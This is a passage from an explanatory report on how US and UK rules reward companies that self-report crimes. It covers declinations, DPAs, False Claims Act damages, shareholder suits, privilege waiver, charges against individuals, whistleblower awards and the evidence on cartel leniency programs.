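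BCL Solicitors doubt that many companies could prove the UK defense. Once a serious offense comes to light, prosecutors and judges can nearly always find missed warnings or failed controls, and the firm expects them to judge those failures with hindsight. It concludes that offenses of failing to prevent a crime, combined with DPAs, discourage companies from investigating. *SFO publishes significant new guidance on evaluating corporate compliance programmes* (Craggs, Jenkins and Prato, 2025) explains that the SFO assesses how compliance programs work in practice, an approach it set out in November 2025. This should favor companies that actually monitor their staff over those that have only written policies.

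### Which system better rewards looking?

For a company deciding whether to monitor its staff, the UK defenses have an advantage over a declination because they can also protect a company whose audits missed the offense. They therefore reduce the expected cost of searching even when the search fails, but they don't reduce civil damages.

The US system gives companies a stronger reason to report the offenses they find. A declination removes the criminal fine, while a UK deferred prosecution agreement normally leaves half of it. The US sentencing guidelines also take away a company's credit for its compliance program if the company unreasonably delays reporting an offense. The UK defenses depend on the procedures a company had in place to prevent the crime, so a company with good procedures can find an offense, stop it, not report it and still rely on the defense.

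A UK company that reports itself may have to choose between seeking a DPA and arguing in court that its procedures were adequate. To get a DPA for failing to prevent bribery, Ultra accepted that its procedures had been inadequate. A company that believes its procedures were good enough can report and then contest any charge, but it risks a conviction if the court disagrees. The SFO can't remove this risk by offering a cheaper DPA, because Schedule 17 ties the penalty to the fine after a guilty plea, and only Parliament can change that.

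## What civil and regulatory exposure follows a report to prosecutors?

A declination settles only the criminal case that the US Justice Department could have brought. Other agencies, state governments and anyone who lost money can still act on the same facts, and they usually need less proof. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant generally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not.

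| Who may still act | What they can seek |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department's civil lawyers | Multiple damages and penalties for fraud on the government |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Profits and penalties from companies that kept false accounts or misled investors |
| Sanctions and export agencies | Civil penalties, often without proof of intent |
| State attorneys general | Penalties and compensation under state law, and sometimes criminal charges |
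| Foreign authorities | Fines or prosecution under their own laws |
| Shareholders | Losses from a fall in the share price, or damages from directors |
| Customers | Refunds and damages |
| Competitors | Profits on business they lost because of the offense |

Farrell and Rybarczyk, former federal prosecutors now at the law firm Kelley Drye, consider this exposure the most significant drawback of reporting.

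Prosecutors may share a company's report with civil and regulatory lawyers. Under the Department of Justice's *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings*, criminal, civil and agency lawyers should communicate early and regularly, and consider every kind of remedy as soon as a case arrives. They should also consider gathering evidence without grand jury subpoenas, because secrecy rules limit how prosecutors can share what a grand jury obtains. Those rules generally don't cover a company's voluntary report.

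A company is still better placed in civil court after a declination than after a conviction. A company convicted of fraud can't deny the essential facts when the government sues it over the same transaction, whereas after a declination the government must prove them. Compensation paid as a condition of the declination can also reduce later claims, since victims generally can't recover the same loss twice. Campus Eye, the optometry practice, agreed to pay $1 million in victim compensation, according to Cozen O'Connor's *DOJ Grants Corporate Declination Under New Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026).

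### Fraud on the government

The largest civil risk for many contractors and health care companies is the False Claims Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* (2020). Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The penalty is currently $14,308 to $28,619, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in False Claims Act Recoveries*.

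A court may lower the multiple to two, but no further, for a company that reports itself. The company must give federal investigators everything it knows within 30 days of first obtaining the information, and then cooperate fully. It must also report before the government has begun any action over the violation, and without knowing of an investigation.

The table uses the example of the manufacturer that saved $10 million by skipping tests a government contract required. Here, the government also lost $10 million and received 200 false invoices from the company. The calculations assume that the profit the company gives up counts toward what it owes in the civil case, that a court adds no per-claim penalties when it doubles the damages, and that the company gets no other civil credit.

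| What the company does | Civil bill | Criminal fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports within 30 days and gets a declination | $20m | None | $20m |
| Misses the 30 days but still gets a declination | $32.9m to $35.7m | None | $32.9m to $35.7m |
| Waits, and cooperates once caught | $32.9m to $35.7m | $6m to $12m | $38.9m to $47.7m |

Even the company that reports fastest pays more in civil damages than the criminal fine it avoids. If it meets the 30-day deadline, reporting lowers its expected payment only when the chance of getting caught exceeds a threshold of between 42% and 51%. If it misses the deadline, the threshold rises to between 73% and 86%. The prosecutor's offer is less attractive when the company owes the same civil damages whether or not it reports, because the criminal fine is then a small part of the total.

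Thirty days is short for an internal investigation, and the period starts when the company obtains the information. But the Justice Department can still give credit in a settlement to companies that miss the deadline. Its *Guidelines for Taking Disclosure, Cooperation, and Remediation into Account* say that its lawyers may reduce the multiple or the penalties, but the government must still recover its full loss, including interest, the cost of investigating and any whistleblower's share. In the example, a settlement could therefore cost little more than $10 million.

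This credit is discretionary and doesn't cover information the law already requires a company to disclose. Federal contractors must report credible evidence of certain violations, so the manufacturer might earn credit only for help beyond those required reports. The guidelines also give companies a modest reason to monitor themselves, because government lawyers may consider an existing compliance program when they decide whether a company knowingly committed a violation, which can determine whether it is liable at all.

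Under the False Claims Act, a company that overcharged the government by innocent mistake doesn't owe multiple damages for the mistake. But once an audit reveals the overpayment, the company can become liable if it knowingly and improperly keeps the money. Ignoring obvious warnings doesn't protect a company, because "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard.

Health care companies that self-report can still pay tens of millions of dollars. HealthSun, a health insurer, received a declination in October 2023 after reporting a scheme run by a former director, but it agreed to repay about $53 million in Medicare overpayments, according to the Department of Justice's *HealthSun Health Plans, Inc*. A home-health company paid $34 million in January 2026 to settle False Claims Act allegations, even though it earned cooperation credit, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims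 Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

A report can also cost a company's business partners money. WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers* (2026) describes TVH, a group of medical providers that in 2024 reported invalid diagnosis codes to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. TVH later settled with the Justice Department, and three insurance plans that had benefited from the codes agreed to return related overpayments.

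### Bars on government business

Even without a conviction, a federal agency can suspend a company from new contracts or debar it, usually for up to three years. Contracting officials are supposed to use these powers to protect the government, not to punish, and they consider whether the company reported the misconduct and fixed its causes. A company can also be debarred solely because its executives knowingly failed to disclose credible evidence of certain kinds of fraud on a contract.

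The contracting agency makes these decisions and chooses how much weight to give a company's disclosure and corrective measures. The Justice Department may tell the agency about them under its False Claims Act guidelines.

In health care, some bars are automatic. A company convicted of certain crimes, including Medicare fraud, generally loses access to federal health programs for at least five years, according to Mayer Brown's *DOJ And HHS-OIG Announce Coordinated Self-Disclosure Policy For Criminal Health Care Fraud* (2026). A declination prevents this automatic bar because there is no conviction. For a hospital or insurer that depends on Medicare, keeping that access can be worth far more than the criminal fine.

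### Shareholder suits

When a public company announces that it has found a crime, its share price may fall, and investors who bought beforehand may sue. In a typical federal securities case, they must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that the statement caused their loss. Judges often dismiss claims based on vague statements about ethics. A company that found bribery and then told investors its controls were sound is much more exposed, because its own investigation can show that it knew the statement was false.

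Cognizant, an American technology services company, paid far more to shareholders than to the government after reporting itself. In September 2016 it announced an internal investigation into possible bribery in India, and its shares fell by about 13% in a day. The Justice Department declined to prosecute in February 2019, citing Cognizant's prompt report. The company paid the department and the SEC a total of about $28 million, which included a $6 million civil penalty, and it paid no criminal fine. In 2021 it agreed to settle a shareholder class action for $95 million.

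| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | None |
| Payments to the Justice Department and SEC | About $28m |
| Shareholder settlement | $95m |
| Total before legal costs | About $123m |

The company might have paid some of the $123 million even if it hadn't reported the bribery. If a journalist had exposed it, shareholders would probably have sued, and prosecutors might have added a fine. But if nobody had exposed it, the company would have paid none of this. Insurers often cover part of a shareholder settlement, and a privately owned company has no public share price to fall.

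Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for breaching the *Caremark* duty to monitor it.

### What prosecutors receive, plaintiffs may obtain

Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection normally cover a lawyer's investigation. Work-product protection applies to material prepared because of expected litigation. A company can lose either protection by sharing the material with an outsider. Selective waiver would let the company share protected material with the government and still withhold it from everyone else.

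The Eighth Circuit accepted selective waiver in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had hired a law firm to investigate possible bribery and had given the SEC the firm's report. A customer that accused Diversified of bribing its employees asked for the report, but the court ruled that Diversified had waived privilege only toward the SEC. The judges worried that a broader waiver would discourage companies from hiring outside lawyers to investigate them.

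Most other federal appeals courts that have considered selective waiver have rejected it. In *In re Qwest* (2006), the telephone company Qwest had given the Justice Department and the SEC more than 220,000 pages of protected documents under confidentiality agreements. The Tenth Circuit let shareholders' lawyers obtain them. The court doubted that companies needed selective waiver to cooperate, since Qwest had cooperated without assurance that courts would recognize it.

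The Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), which arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. A lawyer for the heirs of the character's creators had given prosecutors documents stolen from his firm to help them investigate the theft. The court held that DC Comics, the opposing side, could then demand the documents, even though the lawyer was the reported victim and prosecutors had promised to limit disclosure.

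Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, sharing one protected document with a federal agency waives protection for related documents only if the waiver was intentional and fairness requires considering them together. Some courts have left open the possibility that a confidentiality agreement can preserve work-product protection.

Companies can earn credit by giving prosecutors the facts while withholding protected interview memoranda, but the two are hard to separate in practice because prosecutors want each fact tied to its source. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), a federal magistrate judge in Florida found that a law firm had waived work-product protection for interview notes by describing them orally to the SEC.

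Selective waiver would also not protect the underlying facts, which privilege never covered. A self-report identifies the relevant emails, accounts and employees, and plaintiffs can then seek the same evidence from the company.

### The policy against stacked penalties

In 2018 the Justice Department adopted a policy against "piling on," or imposing unnecessary duplicate fines, penalties and forfeitures for the same misconduct. Its lawyers should coordinate with one another to avoid this, but they need only "endeavor, as appropriate" to coordinate with other federal, state and foreign authorities. The policy doesn't prevent department lawyers from seeking restitution for victims or recovering money the government lost.

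*Guidance on Coordinating Corporate Resolution Penalties* (Galeotti, 2025) narrowed this help for companies dealing with the department's Criminal Division. Prosecutors there generally shouldn't credit a company's payments to another domestic agency against a criminal penalty that would go to the Crime Victims Fund, unless that agency uses its penalties to support victims in a similar way. They also shouldn't give up money that could compensate the crime's victims unless the other agency has an effective way to compensate them.

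Suppose a company faces a $20 million criminal penalty and pays a regulator $12 million that goes into the Treasury's general fund. Under the 2018 policy, prosecutors could count the $12 million toward their penalty, so the company would pay $20 million in total. Under Galeotti's memo they generally wouldn't, so the company would pay $32 million. The company must also ask for coordination well before it settles with the regulator, and must typically pay the regulator within a year of the criminal settlement.

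The policy offers less to a company that receives a declination, because the company has no criminal fine to reduce. The company benefits mainly if another agency counts the company's disgorgement toward a civil penalty, as the Commerce Department partly did for Bosch. The policy also does not reduce damages owed to private plaintiffs, who do not have to coordinate with anyone.

### Lower damages for confessing cartel members

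Antitrust is the main area in which US law reduces what a self-reporting company owes private plaintiffs. Victims of price-fixing can normally recover triple damages, and each member of the cartel is liable for all the harm the cartel caused. Under the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA), a company that receives leniency from prosecutors can avoid both rules.

If a cartel overcharges its customers by $100 million, including $20 million on one member's sales, that member could face a judgment of up to $300 million. With ACPERA's protection, it would owe $20 million. The other members remain liable for the rest, so victims can still recover the full amount. Few other rewards for reporting can reduce a company's civil liability this much without reducing victims' compensation, because few offenses have several wrongdoers who each owe the whole amount.

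To qualify for reduced damages under the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA), which Congress made permanent in 2020, a company must cooperate satisfactorily with the plaintiffs, including by giving them a full account of the facts and relevant documents. A judge decides whether it did enough, so the company can't be certain of the reduction when it approaches prosecutors. The law doesn't cover damages claims abroad or companies that report bribery, fraud or sanctions offenses.

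### One report for health care fraud

On October 15, 2026, the Justice Department and the health inspector general announced a joint policy for companies that find possible crimes affecting federal health programs. A company that makes a qualifying report to the department's Health Care Fraud Section can now earn credit from both. The inspector general normally settles such cases for at least 1.5 times the loss, and can agree not to use its discretionary power to exclude the company from federal programs. At that minimum, a company would pay $15 million on a $10 million loss, compared with $30 million at triple damages.

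A report to the inspector general alone, as with other regulators, generally doesn't earn a declination from prosecutors. National Law Review's *A More Unified Path to Self-Disclosure* (2026) points out that the company must therefore judge whether conduct may be criminal before it knows all the facts. It also notes that prosecutors encourage a company to report before its internal investigation ends, while the inspector general, under its own program, expects the company to investigate first.

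The joint policy includes no procedure for coordinating with the department's civil lawyers. Legal 500's *DOJ, HHS-OIG Streamline Healthcare Fraud Self-Disclosures, But Leave Civil FCA Exposure Unaddressed* (2026) calls this omission striking because the policy acknowledges that the same misconduct can lead to criminal, civil and administrative enforcement. It adds that a False Claims Act case may cost many health care companies much more than administrative or even criminal proceedings. Companies can still negotiate a civil settlement and ask for the department's usual credit. Health care organizations that voluntarily disclose False Claims Act violations may also be able to pay less than half the usual fines, according to *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations* (Appel, 2026).

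The joint policy does not protect a company from mandatory exclusion if its case ends in a conviction. It also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, and National Law Review's *DOJ and HHS-OIG Coordinate Healthcare Fraud Self-Disclosures* (2026) cautions that the policy's benefits may not extend to individuals.

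## How do charges against individuals and whistleblower awards change the decision?

A company that wants credit for reporting an offense must tell prosecutors who committed it. The executives who decide whether to report may be among the people it must name, and the credit does not protect them because, as A&O Shearman notes, the CEP applies only to companies.

In the earlier worked example, reporting a known offense saved the company $3.5 million on average. But for an executive who took part, reporting raises the chance that prosecutors learn of the offense from 15% to near certainty. That executive has a strong personal reason to argue against reporting, or to make sure nobody orders an audit.

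Managers who broke no law can also lose from a report, because the company has to discipline supervisors who failed in their oversight. More junior staff have reason to say little to the company's investigators, although they may lose their jobs if they refuse to talk. The lawyers who interview them represent the company, which can pass on what they say to prosecutors. If staff stay quiet, the company takes longer to establish the facts and may miss the deadline for a prompt report.

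Boards can reduce the conflict by giving the decision to directors who had no part in the events. A change of owners can have the same effect. At Campus Eye, the majority investor had removed the founder before prosecutors indicted him and declined to prosecute the company.

### From the Yates memorandum to the present policy

In a September 2015 memorandum, Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates told federal prosecutors not to give a company any cooperation credit unless it disclosed all relevant facts about the individuals involved. Previously, a company could earn partial credit while saying little about its executives. Yates also told prosecutors to focus on individuals from the start of an investigation.

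Companies complained that tracing every minor participant made investigations slow and expensive. In November 2018 the department relaxed the rule, requiring companies to identify only people who were substantially involved in or responsible for the offense. It restored the stricter version in October 2021, and the current policy keeps it, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026).

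The department presents leniency for companies as a way to reach individuals. Mondaq's *Compliance And Self-Disclosure Of Misconduct Must Be Top Priorities For Corporate Organizations* reports that the Criminal Division made individual offenders its top enforcement priority in May 2025. When the department issued the CEP in 2026, Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, said it encouraged companies to come forward "so that we may hold accountable the individual wrongdoers" (quoted in Baker Botts' *One Policy For All*).

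Executives' involvement can also hurt the company's own case. The Fraud Division's October 2026 directive requires prosecutors to give great weight to management's knowledge of or involvement in a scheme when they decide on charges, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*.

### How often prosecutors charge individuals

In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 DPAs and NPAs that federal prosecutors made with companies between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in connection with 34% of the agreements, 414 people in all. Most of those charged were not top executives.

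Those figures predate the Yates memorandum and don't separate companies that reported themselves from companies that prosecutors caught. A self-report may make charges against individuals more likely, because it gives prosecutors names and evidence. One day after the indictment of HealthSun's former director, Kenia Valle Boza, prosecutors announced that they would not charge the insurer, according to Mondaq's *Criminal Indictment For Medicare Advantage Fraud*.

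Charges against individuals don't always lead to a conviction. In February 2019, prosecutors declined to charge Cognizant but announced bribery charges against its former president and former chief legal officer. The Justice Department dropped both cases in April 2025, after President Trump paused enforcement of the foreign bribery law. By then Cognizant had paid the government and its shareholders.

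### Acquittals after UK agreements

The SFO has a much worse record against individuals. In four cases it charged 11 people after their companies had accepted DPAs, and it convicted none of them.

| Company | DPA | Company's penalty or total payment | Outcome for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarclad | July 2016 | About £6.6m in total | Jury acquitted all three in July 2019 |
| Tesco Stores | April 2017 | £129m penalty | Judge found no case against two in late 2018; SFO dropped the case against the third in January 2019 |
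| Serco Geografix | July 2019 | £19.2m penalty | Trial of two collapsed in April 2021 after the SFO failed to disclose evidence properly |
| G4S Care & Justice Services | July 2020 | £38.5m penalty | SFO dropped the case against all three in March 2023 |

The court referred to Sarclad as XYZ when it approved the agreement. The SFO also closed its investigation of individuals at Rolls-Royce in 2019 without charging anyone.

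These outcomes raise doubts about the agreements because a company's guilt usually depends on an individual's. At the time, a company could be guilty of fraud or false accounting in England only through a person senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will." Even the offense of failing to prevent bribery requires that somebody has paid a bribe. If every suspect is innocent, it is hard to see what crime the company committed.

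Tesco's case is the most damaging. The company's agreed statement of facts said that executives knew it had overstated its profits, and the executives had no right to contest this. The trial judge then ruled that the evidence against two of them was too weak to put to a jury, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The collapsed Serco and G4S prosecutions show less about whether anyone was guilty, because no jury reached a verdict on the evidence. A company may also admit facts that prosecutors could not prove against an individual who fights the charge.

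A company's lawyers can reasonably ask whether the SFO would have won against the company either. The DPA cost Rolls-Royce £497.3 million, and a conviction after trial would have cost it £736.3 million. On those figures, if an acquittal costs nothing, going to trial is cheaper on average when the chance of conviction is below about 68%. This calculation leaves out legal fees and the damage a conviction does to the business, which may be why companies settle anyway.

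The acquittals may make guilty executives less afraid of self-reporting by their company. But the defendants waited years for their cases to end, so innocent executives still have good reason to fear it.

### What whistleblowers can earn

An employee who knows of an offense can also report it, and several US programs pay for the information.

| Program | Award | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | 15% to 30% of what the government recovers | The whistleblower sues on the government's behalf |
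| SEC | 10% to 30% of the money collected | Sanctions exceed $1 million |
| Justice Department corporate pilot | Up to 30% of the first $100 million forfeited, and up to 5% of the next $400 million | Net forfeiture exceeds $1 million |
| Antitrust Division and Postal Service | 15% to 30% of the recovery | The offense affects the Postal Service, which can include use of the mail |
| Fraud Division | $10,000 to $30,000 | The tip leads to criminal charges |

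The SEC's whistleblower program is the model for most of the others. It had awarded more than $2.2 billion by late 2024, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports that annual payments fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. The 2025 awards went to 48 people, an average of $1.25 million each.

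The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Wang (2026) reports in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* that the SEC had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people that fiscal year by August 10, 2026. That averages about $3.5 million each, which is more than in 2025, even though the article's title refers to a historic low.

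The Justice Department started its three-year corporate whistleblower pilot on August 1, 2024. It first covered financial crime, foreign and domestic corruption, and health care fraud against private insurers and patients, where other programs left gaps. Quinn (2026), in *Whistleblowers Welcomed*, lists four areas added in 2025: customs fraud, immigration offenses, sanctions and cartel-related crimes, and fraud in federal contracts and programs. Here "cartel" means a criminal organization, not a group of price-fixers.

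The largest possible award is $50 million, but the Justice Department compensates victims first and alone decides whether to pay, according to whistleblower.law's *DOJ Corporate Whistleblower Program*. As of March 2026, the pilot had paid nobody. A revision that year let people apply even if they also qualify for another program, although National Law Review notes that they can't collect twice for the same misconduct.

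The antitrust whistleblower program began in July 2025 and paid its first award, $1 million, the following January. The whistleblower's tip about rigged online auctions of used cars led the auction company EBLOCK to accept a DPA and a $3.28 million fine. A Justice Department official described a "race to report," according to National Law Review's *DOJ Pays First $1 Million Award Under New Antitrust Whistleblower Program* (2026). The department has said that the awards encourage employees to "beat their companies to the Division's doorstep," as quoted in Cohen's *DOJ Is Serious About New Criminal Whistleblower Programs Involving Fraud And Antitrust* (2026).

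On October 20, 2026, the Justice Department added small, fast payments for tips about health care fraud and fraud on many government programs. Most whistleblower programs pay only after a case ends, but this one pays once a tip leads to charges (Justice Department, 2026). Recipients can still seek a larger award elsewhere.

Employees who took an active part in the fraud can't receive these payments, under the terms on the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) page, but they may be able to get a non-prosecution agreement, which is more valuable. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan and Brooklyn run pilot programs that offer these agreements to certain offenders who come forward, and the Fraud Division's directive calls for incentives for participants too. An employee who helped commit an offense and expects the company to name everyone involved therefore has a reason to report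 first.

All these programs pay for information about violations of law, so an AI developer's employee who reports a dangerous but lawful system would earn nothing from them. California does protect some employees who make such reports from retaliation.

British authorities offer less. The Competition and Markets Authority pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels. In November 2025, the tax authority introduced awards for tips that lead it to collect at least £1.5 million in tax, set at 15% to 30% of the amount collected. In early 2024, Nick Ephgrave called for paying whistleblowers in SFO cases, but the agency still had no such program at the end of 2025.

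### The 120-day window

If the Justice Department's prior knowledge of an offense always disqualified a company's report, many companies would lose declinations because a paid whistleblower had reported first. Under an exception, a company can still qualify if the whistleblower also complained internally and the company reports within 120 days of that complaint.

The May 2025 policy gave companies the full 120 days to report. The 2026 version also requires them to report "as soon as reasonably practicable," which Paul, Weiss describes as a stricter standard. A company that confirms a complaint in three weeks and then waits three months may therefore fail to qualify under the 2026 version. Mondaq's *DOJ Issues First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* advises companies to assume that anyone who complains internally has also gone to prosecutors, or soon will.

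Complex investigations can easily take longer than 120 days. Extreme Networks, for example, went to prosecutors about six months after its first whistleblower complaint.

The exception doesn't help a company whose employee reports only to the government, because there is no internal complaint to start the 120 days. If the company reports later without knowing about the tip, it can usually expect near-miss treatment at best. The exception also doesn't apply to antitrust offenses.

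The rules give employees some reason to complain internally first. Under the SEC's program and the Justice Department pilot, an employee who reports to the government within 120 days of complaining internally is treated as if they had reported on the date of the internal complaint. The SEC can also increase an award for someone who used the company's own channels. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the anti-retaliation protections of the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's program, cover only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who complains only to a manager has to rely on other laws for protection.

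### The race between a company and its staff

The possibility of a tip can be added to the earlier model. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities discover the offense some other way, and *w* the chance that an employee reports it. If the two are independent, the overall chance of detection is

1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

In the worked example, a 20% chance that an employee reports the offense raises a silent company's chance of detection from 15% to 32%, and the expected cost of silence from $28.5 million to $60.8 million. At $25 million, reporting is now a much better choice. Jones Day's *Special Delivery* (2026) describes this effect when it says that awards change a company's calculation about self-reporting.

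The effect on looking for offenses depends on who already knows about them. The table compares three situations, on the assumptions that a company pays an extra $10 million fine if its employee gets to prosecutors first, and that any employee who would report always gets there first. These assumptions add as much as $2 million to the average cost of reporting.

| Expected cost | Nobody would report | 20% chance of a tip, with or without an audit | 20% chance of a tip, but only after an audit |
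|---|---|---|---|
| Company never finds the offense | $14m | $39.2m | $14m |
| Finds it and stays silent | $28.5m | $60.8m | $60.8m |
| Finds it and reports | $25m | $27m | $27m |
| Effect of finding it, with the best response | Costs $11m | Saves $12.2m | Costs $13m |

If a colleague of the offender already knows about the offense, ignorance no longer protects the company, and an audit lets it report before the colleague does. In this example, a free audit becomes worthwhile once the chance of a tip exceeds about 9.5%. Whistleblower awards make tips more likely, so they encourage the company to audit, which the earlier remedies struggled to do, without changing the penalty or the price of reporting.

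If the offense is so well hidden that only an audit would reveal it, awards have the opposite effect. The auditors, the engineers they interview and everyone who receives the report become potential whistleblowers, and the knowledge penalty grows from $11 million to $13 million. Most cases fall between these two. If an audit raises the chance of a tip from 5% to 20%, for instance, finding the offense costs the company $6.7 million.

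A written finding is especially risky because it gives a potential whistleblower proof. Companies can't rely on the people who wrote it to stay silent. The SEC generally doesn't pay compliance staff and internal auditors for information they learn through their work, but it can make an exception 120 days after they report the information to senior legal or compliance officers or the board's audit committee. A company that commissions an audit should therefore decide beforehand who will act on the findings and how quickly.

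Lawyers may respond by limiting who sees the results or by delivering them orally. That reduces the chance of a tip, but it also makes the problem harder for the company to fix.

### Do awards draw reports away from the company?

When the SEC designed its whistleblower program in 2010 and 2011, many companies asked it to require employees to complain internally first. The companies feared that staff would save up evidence for the government while the offense grew. The SEC declined, partly because some employees would not trust their managers with a complaint.

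According to the SEC's annual reports from around 2020, about 80% of award winners who were current or former employees of the company had first raised their concerns internally or knew that the company was already aware of the problem. This suggests that awards have not stopped employees from reporting internally. But the figure covers only successful claimants, and no one knows how many employees would have reported internally without the awards.

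Companies have much to lose if employees stop using those channels. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), analyzed more than a million reports to the internal hotlines of US companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower total settlements over the next three years. Hotline use may not explain the whole difference, because well-run companies may both attract more internal reports and commit fewer offenses.

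### Do awards expose and deter fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds that took place at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, such as how many employees see the bills.

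*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, comes closer to isolating the effect of money. It uses appeals court decisions that changed what whistleblowers could expect to gain from False Claims Act suits in some parts of the country but not others. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined or settled a larger share of them, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract weak claims.

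Deterrence is harder to measure, because nobody observes the frauds that don't happen. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that the SEC program newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies already exposed to them through state laws. They estimate that the program reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies by 12% to 22% relative to the others.

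Jetson Leder-Luis studied large whistleblower cases against Medicare fraud in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023). He used Medicare's spending on other kinds of care to estimate what it would have spent on the treatments at issue without the lawsuits. Cases that brought in $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare nearly $19 billion, about ten times as much. He chose major cases, so the ratio for an ordinary tip is probably lower.

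## Do these rewards make companies report more?

Rewards probably bring in more reports from cartel members and, less certainly, from companies that break environmental rules. There is little evidence on whether they increase reports of bribery or accounting fraud. The effect is hard to measure in all these fields because nobody can count undetected offenses and companies choose whether to report.

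The number of reports equals the number of offenses, times the share that companies find, times the share of those that they report. If companies commit 1,000 offenses a year, find 10% of them and report 20% of what they find, prosecutors receive 20 reports. Suppose the government then offers a reward and the number of reports rises to 30. Companies may now be reporting 30% of what they find, which is what the government wanted. They may instead be looking harder and finding 15% of their offenses. Or they may be committing 1,500 offenses because the reward has reduced the penalty they expect.

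It is hard to measure how reporting affects a company because companies choose whether to report. Those that report may have better managers, milder offenses or more reason to expect exposure than those that stay silent. A simple comparison of the two groups can't separate these differences from the effect of reporting.

### Immunity for the first cartel member to confess

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division promises not to prosecute the first cartel member to confess and cooperate. Later members can get at most a lower fine. Before 1993, leniency was at prosecutors' discretion and was unavailable once they had opened an investigation. A reform that year made it automatic for qualifying companies that report before an investigation, allowed it afterward, and extended it to executives who cooperate. Since 2022, a company must also report promptly after discovering the offense.

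Limiting immunity to one company makes cartel members race to report. Each member knows that it will face prosecution, with a former partner as the main witness, if another member reports first.

By 2001, applications had risen more than tenfold since the reform. In 2000 Scott Hammond, a senior official in the division, said that the program had exposed more international cartels over five years than search warrants, secret recordings and FBI interrogations combined. Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent (2023) quote his claim in their research survey, *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust*, and conclude that later work has qualified it.

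Confessions can surge without cartels becoming rarer. If a program gives large discounts on fines to every cartel member that confesses, companies may profit by forming a cartel, reporting it, paying little and starting again.

### Cartel discoveries after the 1993 reform

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found a way to learn about hidden cartels from the ones that prosecutors exposed. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 industries could each support a cartel. Each year, 10% of the industries without a cartel form one, and prosecutors expose 10% of existing cartels, whose industries then go back to competing. The number of cartels settles at 500, and prosecutors expose 50 a year.

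| | Discoveries in the first year | Discoveries per year in the long run | Cartels in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Detection doubles, formation unchanged | 100 | 67 | 333 |
| Detection doubles, formation halves | 100 | 40 | 200 |

Better detection immediately raises the number of cartels discovered. If that number later falls below its original level, companies must also be forming fewer cartels, because better detection alone would keep it higher than before.

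Miller applied a model of this kind to every cartel case the Justice Department filed over 20 years. Discoveries rose around the time of the reform and then fell below their earlier level. He estimated that the detection rate had risen by about 62% and that the rate at which companies formed cartels had fallen by about 59%.

This is the best field evidence that a reward for confessing can both expose and deter offenses, but it comes from one reform in one country. In the model, leniency accounts for the changes, but other things also changed in the 1990s. For example, the division turned to large international cartels, which take more work per case. That shift could have reduced the number of discoveries even if cartels were just as common.

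Connor (2008), in *The United States Department of Justice Antitrust Division's Cartel Enforcement*, judged the period from 1990 to 2007 less favorably. He found evidence that discovered cartels, especially international ones, were becoming more numerous, larger and more harmful, while the number of investigations had not risen much. The discovery of larger cartels could mean that leniency was exposing cartels that prosecutors used to miss, or that companies were still willing to form very large cartels despite the program.

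### The European record

The European Union introduced leniency in 1996 and revised it in 2002 and 2006. Brenner (2009), as summarized by Hinloopen and colleagues, examined 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. After 1996, fines rose and investigations were 1.5 years shorter on average, which suggests that confessions gave the Commission better evidence. But Brenner found no increase in the number of cartels detected.

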